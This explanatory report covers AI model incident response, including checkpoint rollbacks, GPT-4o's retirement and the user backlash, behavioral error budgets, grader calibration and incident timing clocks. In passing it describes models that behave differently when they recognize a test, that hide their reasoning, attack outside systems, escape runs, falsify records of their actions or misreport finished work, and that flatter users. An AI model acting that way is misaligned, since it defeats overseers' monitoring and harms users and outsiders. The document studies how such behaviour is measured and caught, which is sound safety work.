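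But a checkpoint can contain the beginnings of a behavior that tests don't yet detect. Given adversarial prompts meant to elicit bad answers, an early checkpoint of another model, Qwen3-235B, did about as badly as the fully trained version. Wang and colleagues also found the toxic persona feature rising when only 5% of the training data was bad, while misalignment scores were still zero. Engineers should therefore roll back to a checkpoint somewhat earlier than the last one that tested clean, and could use features like this one to decide how much earlier.

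Anthropic has not published how often either habit appeared before or after the rollback. The account also comes from Anthropic's own description of its safety work, where a failed rollback would have been less likely to appear. Still, the habits were easy to recognize and their sources were fairly clear, so the plan had a good chance of working. Engineers would have no early sign of recklessness that appears only after hours of work on an impossible task.

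### When there is no good version to return to

An older model often has the same fault in a milder or less familiar form. After the April 2025 rollback, ChatGPT's users got back a version that still flattered them. Anthropic had the same problem in 2026, since it had already described biased reasoning and recklessness in the system cards of earlier models. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint of Mythos 5 could even have made things worse, because the midway checkpoint Anthropic examined had a worse score for biased reasoning than the finished model.

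Sometimes the fault has instead passed to later models, as happened with the goblins and GPT-5.5. Withdrawing the first faulty model doesn't repair those later models, so the company also has to trace which ones learned from its outputs.

The faulty model may also be the only one that can do what its users need. Suppose a company has built its software around a model's new ability to work unattended for several hours. Rolling back to last year's model would break that software, so the model's developer may prefer a filter or corrective training even when the older model is better behaved.

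### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

Users may also like the model that the company wants to remove. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, it lost access to the older models, and conversations begun with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o as part of a product upgrade, not in response to an incident, but the withdrawal would also have remedied the model's sycophancy. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that called it "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history". The user who posted it said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described people who had lost a model they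 used as a therapist or friend.

Altman soon gave in and promised on Reddit to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and to watch how much they used it. By August 12 it was available to all paying users by default, and Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

OpenAI gave that notice on January 29, 2026, 15 days before it permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used the feedback to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more warmth and a choice of styles. That percentage somewhat understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. If ChatGPT still had at least the 500 million weekly users it had the previous spring, 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

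Some users didn't accept the second withdrawal of GPT-4o either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on their attempts to recreate it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still use the model through the API, so the withdrawal applied only to ChatGPT.

The backlash is a good reason to plan a harmful model's withdrawal but a poor reason to keep the model, since the people most attached to a flattering model may include those it harms most. OpenAI removed a source of emotional support overnight and restored it within days, which was probably worse for vulnerable users than a gradual change with a warmer replacement ready. If a model attacks computers, the company should withdraw it immediately despite complaints.

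### Public weights

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it had kept the weights to itself. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this option. It can release a corrected version and take down the original download, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines or make their owners update. It may not know who has them. Ordinary open-source software has the same problem with old versions, but its users can often install a small patch without changing how the rest of the program behaves.

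Some owners will also have reasons to prefer the faulty version. It may perform better at their task, or they may want the behavior that the developer tried to remove. Owners who install the correction can still undo it with further training, and Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model repaired by fine-tuning could quickly return to the faulty behavior.

Prompt edits and output filters don't solve this, because whoever runs the model can remove them. A developer that wants to publish weights therefore has to do its most demanding tests before release, including tests of how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

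## Error budgets and repair times worked out for model behavior

A company that tests a model for a bad behavior must also decide how much of it to accept. Reliability engineers decide in advance how much failure to accept from a web service by setting a service level objective and an error budget. Some practitioners want to do the same for model behavior.

### The case for a behavioral SLO

An invented fact doesn't use up any of an ordinary error budget, because the request itself succeeds, as the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) points out. In *Dashboards & Dragons*, a talk at a reliability conference in October 2025, Griffith and Furino (2025) of Bloomberg named correctness as a key issue for language models, but the SLOs they worked through covered speed and server errors. One required 99.9% of answers to begin within half a second.

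*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes a budget for an AI agent's decisions:

B = (1 − SLO) × N

Here N is the number of decisions in a period, and B, the error budget, is how many of them may go wrong. Invented actions, policy breaches, actions outside the agent's permitted scope and cost overruns count against the budget, as do conventional failures. Agents earn autonomy by staying within it.

Such a budget could prevent some arguments. In April 2025, OpenAI had good A/B results for its GPT-4o update and a vague objection from its testers. If the company had already set a target for flattery and measured it, the testers would have had a number to support their objection.

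Deciding what to count is difficult. According to *AgentSLA* (2025), AI agents have no agreed quality model on which to base a service contract. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) still listed translating hallucination into contract terms as an open research problem.

### Building an SLO for flattery

Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends measuring good events as a share of all events. For mild flattery, a sensible choice is to count only responses to users who asked for an opinion on their own work. Counting every response would hide the problem. If 2% of responses give such opinions and the model flatters in 5% of those, only 0.1% of all responses are bad, and the model meets a 99.9% target.

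The company also needs a definition of a bad response that people can apply consistently. "Praises the work for a quality it lacks" is a better definition than "too flattering" because a rater can check it against the work. If two raters often disagree about the same responses, the company should improve the definition before setting a strict target.

Next, the company samples its traffic. If 0.1% of responses are bad, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 bad ones, give or take six, which is too few to tell whether the model is well within its budget or over it. A sample of 100,000 will contain about 100, give or take 20. The company should also report results separately by language, product and personality setting, since most of OpenAI's goblins appeared in 2.5% of its traffic.

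Grading 100,000 responses by hand is expensive, so companies use a different model to grade them. Another tianpan.co post, *What 99.9% Uptime Means When Your Model Is Occasionally Wrong*, recommends comparing the model's grades with human judgments from time to time.

With a target of 99.9% and one million responses a month, the error budget is 1,000 bad responses. Engineers watch the burn rate, which is how fast a service uses its budget. In tianpan.co's example, a monthly budget of 5% allows about 0.17% a day. A service that uses 0.5% a day will run out in 10 days, but an alert set at three times the normal rate would fire on the first day.

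Finally, the company decides what happens when the budget runs out. Google freezes launches, which works well for errors that come in bursts and end when engineers fix a fault. But a model that flatters in 0.2% of responses will exceed a 0.1% budget every month until engineers change the model or its prompt, and a freeze on all changes would block that repair. The rule should therefore stop new features but let engineers fix the flattery.

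The company can also reduce an agent's autonomy. Google does something similar with the AI agents that help run its services, as Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe in *AI in SRE*. When the control software detects high risk or an unusual state in production, it stops letting the agent act alone and sends the proposed action to an engineer for approval.

### How a good grader gives a bad count

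Suppose that 1,000 of the million responses are bad, and that the grader catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Then

flags = 0.90 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 999,000 = 900 + 9,990 = 10,890

Only about 8% of the flags are correct. A company that counted every flag as an incident would think it had used nearly eleven times its error budget, when it had used exactly 100% of it.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a form that suits a failure rate:

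true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the correct answer. But the company has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it is really 1%, a small error in the company's figure has a large effect:

| False-alarm rate the company assumes | Estimated bad responses per million |
|---|---|
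| 0.9% | 2,121 |
| 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1.1% | −124 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate either doubles the estimate of bad responses or makes it negative. To measure the rate that precisely with 95% confidence, the company would have to label about 38,000 good responses by hand. Estimating the number of bad responses to within 10% would take about 4.8 million labels, so reading all the traffic would be less work.

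Real calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewer comments on scientific papers were similar. In a check on 164 pairs, the model gave three false alarms on the 94 that were not similar, so its actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from roughly 1% to 9%. A rate in that range is tolerable for counting something common, but useless for counting a fault that occurs in one response out of 1,000.

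Checking the flags by hand works better. If people review a random 1,000 of the 10,890 flags, they will find about 83 correct flags. Assuming the grader catches 90% of bad responses, this puts the total number of bad responses between roughly 800 and 1,200. The review doesn't test that assumption, because the bad responses the grader missed are among the 989,110 it did not flag, where about one in 10,000 is bad.

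A grader can also be better at judging one model than another. Fiedler (2026) studied this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using a measure of grader quality called Youden's J:

J = catch rate + share of negatives correctly passed − 1

On a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), one grader scored 0.38 when judging a Qwen model's answers to biology questions and only 0.09 when judging a Gemma model's. Fiedler found that correcting both models' results with the same calibration could rank the worse model first with high confidence. A company could make the same mistake if it calibrates its grader on the current model and then uses it to compare a new one, so it needs labeled responses from both.

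Sometimes the grader works and the count is still wrong. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. No correction can recover the true rate from a count that is always zero. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

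*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes another production team that found 67 of its checks had been testing empty strings for months. The team now breaks rules on purpose to see whether the checks detect the violations. A company could test a behavioral SLO by adding known bad responses to the sample. This would immediately reveal a disconnected grader and give some idea of the catch rate, though planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

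### Behaviors too rare to count

For some behaviors, the company hopes to see no failures at all. If a model fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

A company that wants to show that its model attacks outside systems in fewer than one run in a million needs three million clean runs. If the model fails once, the company needs about 4.7 million runs in total to support the same claim. At an hour each, three million runs take 342 years of computing time. Even then, an agent used 100 million times a day could attack 100 times a day without exceeding the bound.

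The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three million runs of the same 100 tasks provide little evidence about how the model will behave on a different task. Users bring tasks that no tester thought of, and some deliberately provoke the model. A ten-minute test won't reveal a behavior that appears after ten hours.

Worse, the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose it attacks in one real run out of 1,000, never attacks in a test it recognizes, and recognizes all but one test in 10,000. Three million tests would then include only 300 in which it might attack, and there is a 74% chance that it attacks in none of them. In that case, the company would report an upper bound of one attack per million runs, when the real rate is 1,000 times as high. This is a practical concern because newer Claude models suspect tests much more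 often than Mythos 5 did.

Real traffic avoids both problems, and a large company gets three million real runs quickly. But any attack found this way has already happened. The result also depends on the detector, because a monitor that misses most attacks can report none and make the model look safer than it is.

### Budgets of zero

In their 2024 article for USENIX, Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that error budgets suited Google well when most of its products were simple web services. If a search fails, the user repeats it. But Google now also has to prevent privacy breaches, data loss and regulatory violations. These require "absolute prevention, not just low frequency and rapid mitigation", so Falzone and Treynor Sloss give them an error budget of zero.

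The argument applies well to models. An error budget permits a certain number of failures, which makes sense when the failures are small, reversible and fairly similar. A company would not want to allow ten break-ins a month, or to encourage its engineers to use any remaining allowance on new features.

| Behavior | Suitable budget | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overlong answers | Above zero | They waste a little time and are common enough to count |
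| Mild flattery | Above zero | One unearned compliment does little damage |
| Needless refusal | Above zero | Eliminating it would probably make the model accept harmful requests |
| Encouraging someone to stop taking medication | Zero | The user may suffer lasting harm |
| Revealing another person's private data | Zero | Nobody can make the recipient forget it |
| Attacking an outside system | Zero | The victims never agreed to the risk |
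| Falsifying records of its own actions | Zero | It destroys the evidence for counting other failures |

The CASE proposal puts policy breaches and cost overruns in the same budget, so an agent that kept its costs down could breach policy more often without exceeding the budget. Weighting failures by severity would help, but a break-in would need so much weight that a single one would use up the whole budget, which amounts to a budget of zero for break-ins.

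The same behavior can belong in different rows depending on the user. Flattery is mild when a model praises someone's mediocre poem but may be dangerous when it praises someone's delusion. False reports of finished work are also hard to place. A model that says it ran four tests when it ran three has made a minor error, unless it left out the failing test on purpose. A company could budget for the minor cases only if it investigated enough of them to know that they were minor.

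A good objection to an error budget of zero is that nobody can achieve it or prove that they have. If one failure freezes all launches, a large company may be permanently frozen, or its staff may start finding reasons why an incident doesn't count. A zero target therefore still needs a rule for who stops what after a failure and what evidence allows a restart.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss give part of the answer with the idea of a hazard state, which engineers can detect and act on before any loss occurs. For a model that might attack outsiders, unauthorized internet access is a hazard state. The company can stop the run at that point and set a budget for these interruptions, even though its budget for attacks is zero.

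Their method also lists four ways a control can fail: it can omit a necessary action, take a wrong one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. A monitor that reports an escape but lets the run continue has omitted a necessary action. A company that restarts the run before anyone has explained the escape has probably ended its intervention too soon.

### Anthropic's freeze of April 2026

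By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, because people had to judge each one that automated tools flagged. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally scored the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. Engineers traced this to several configuration errors and found other problems in code that had grown messy over time.

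In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the software that ran the environments and introduced a common specification for environments and rewards, while the owners of each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and returned each one to training only after it had been repaired and had passed a new certification.

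This was a change freeze like the one an error budget imposes, but with no numerical budget. Anthropic's managers decided the system was under too much strain, and the freeze ended after a program of repairs, not when a failure count returned to normal. The company did something similar for security that spring. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work.

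This approach lets a company act before it has a trustworthy count. A budget based on confirmed flaws would have missed the ones that Anthropic's reviewers had wrongly dismissed. But the approach depends entirely on managers choosing to stop. If Anthropic had set a limit of, say, 2% flawed environments and audited a random sample every week, it might well have frozen changes earlier, and outsiders could have held it to that limit.

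Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, but it cannot confirm that the freeze worked because it has no comparable model trained without one.

### Why average repair times mislead

Nash explains in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* that mean time to repair comes from manufacturing. When the same part of a conveyor belt breaks repeatedly, each repair takes about the same time, so the average is informative. Software incidents vary much more in length. Most are short and a few are very long, so the mean depends mainly on how many long ones fall in the period.

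Štěpán Davidovič (2021), a reliability engineer at Google, tested how much this matters. He took records of real incidents from three companies, split each set in two, and shortened the incidents in one half to simulate a tool that worked. He then compared the means and repeated the procedure many times. The sets contained 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, according to slides Nash showed at a USENIX conference, which makes them large by the standards of behavioral incidents.

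Nash, who started a public database of software incidents, repeated the experiment with about 7,000 of them. Nash (2022) says in *Rethinking Reliability* that the average got longer about a third of the time in both studies, despite the improvement. Davidovič concludes in *Incident Metrics in SRE* that such averages are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis".

AI companies have far fewer incidents to average. The three faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, a mean of about 18. If Anthropic had three similar faults the next year and fixed each in half the time, but also had one that took 100 days, the mean would rise to 32 days while the median would fall from 15 to about 12. The median describes the improvement better but barely reflects the incident that users would remember.

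Duration is also a poor measure of harm. Nash found almost no correlation between incidents' length and severity. One company's longest incident in a quarter was a 116-hour update to its logs that worried nobody. Grok's July posts lasted about 16 hours, while the goblin incident lasted months.

Averages can still be useful to a company with enough incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google gave engineers AI-generated guesses about the causes of incidents and reduced mean time to mitigation by 10%. Google ran this as an A/B test and says its immense scale made the measurement possible. If the standard deviation of repair times is twice the mean, an AI company would need roughly 6,000 behavioral incidents in each group to reliably detect a 10% reduction.

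GitLab's *Incident Metrics* describes a more practical approach. The company keeps a target for its average but also aims to mitigate more than 80% of its most serious incidents within 30 minutes and to detect more than 80% of them itself. One very long incident hardly affects these percentages. The share of incidents a company detects itself would be especially informative for AI companies, since users noticed Claude's regressions before Anthropic confirmed them, and Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did.

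### Separate clocks for an incident

A company can learn more from a few incidents by recording several time measurements for each one. Five seem necessary for model behavior. The last column applies them to the goblin habit.

| Clock | When to record the time | OpenAI's goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Users first receive the behavior | Possibly before GPT-5.1 |
| Detection | A monitor or a person first reports it | November 2025 |
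| Mitigation | A temporary measure reduces the harm | Mid-March 2026, when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality |
| Removal of the cause | A version without the cause replaces every faulty one | Not disclosed |
| Verification | Sufficiently large tests confirm that the behavior has gone | No published result |

Each gap between these times suggests a different improvement. A long gap before detection calls for better monitoring, while a long gap before mitigation may mean that nobody had the authority to act. OpenAI received warnings before and after the Hugging Face break-in, and it took weeks to act on the first but only hours to act on the last, so an average would describe neither delay accurately.

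"Removing the cause" needs a strict definition, because OpenAI deleted the Nerdy reward too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5. The repair clock should run until the company has replaced the faulty weights, or has shown that the cause was outside the weights and removed it.

Gaikwad (2026) proposes a more detailed vocabulary in *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services*. The document is one person's draft, not a standard. It was submitted in August to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and expires in February 2027 unless it is renewed.

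Gaikwad found people using MTTR for three different intervals, so the draft avoids the abbreviation and the word "repair". It names each interval by the events that start and end it, such as "Notification-to-Mitigation". Notification is when the information reaches a responsible person, which differs from detection because an alarm can go off where nobody is watching. If users report the problem first, the company records that its own monitoring never detected it.

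The draft separates recovery, when users get good behavior again, from reversion, when the company removes its temporary measures. Gaikwad expects the time between them to be the longest part of many incidents. If a model behaves well only because of an emergency line in its prompt, the incident has reached recovery but not reversion. The draft also has an event for diagnosis, which may happen at any point or never. It has no separate events for removing the cause or verifying the repair, so a company would have to add them.

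Gaikwad requires anyone who publishes an average to include the number of incidents, and recommends the median. With fewer than ten incidents, the 90th percentile is just the longest case. A company should also estimate how many incidents it never noticed, because these are missing from the average. Otherwise, it could shorten its reported times by monitoring less.

Onset is the hardest time to establish. Gaikwad expects companies to report it as undetermined in most cases, because they have usually deleted the relevant records by the time they need them. Companies that have kept their old models, along with the system prompts and software used with each, can send the same prompts to every earlier version and find the first one that misbehaves.

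Prevention can't be measured as a length of time, because a prevented incident never happens. Gaikwad suggests reporting how often incidents of the same class recur, together with the classification used. The result can depend on that classification. Grok's abusive posts of March 2026 count as a recurrence of xAI's July 2025 incident if xAI classed that incident as "adopting a user's hostility", but as something new if it classed it as "praise of Hitler".
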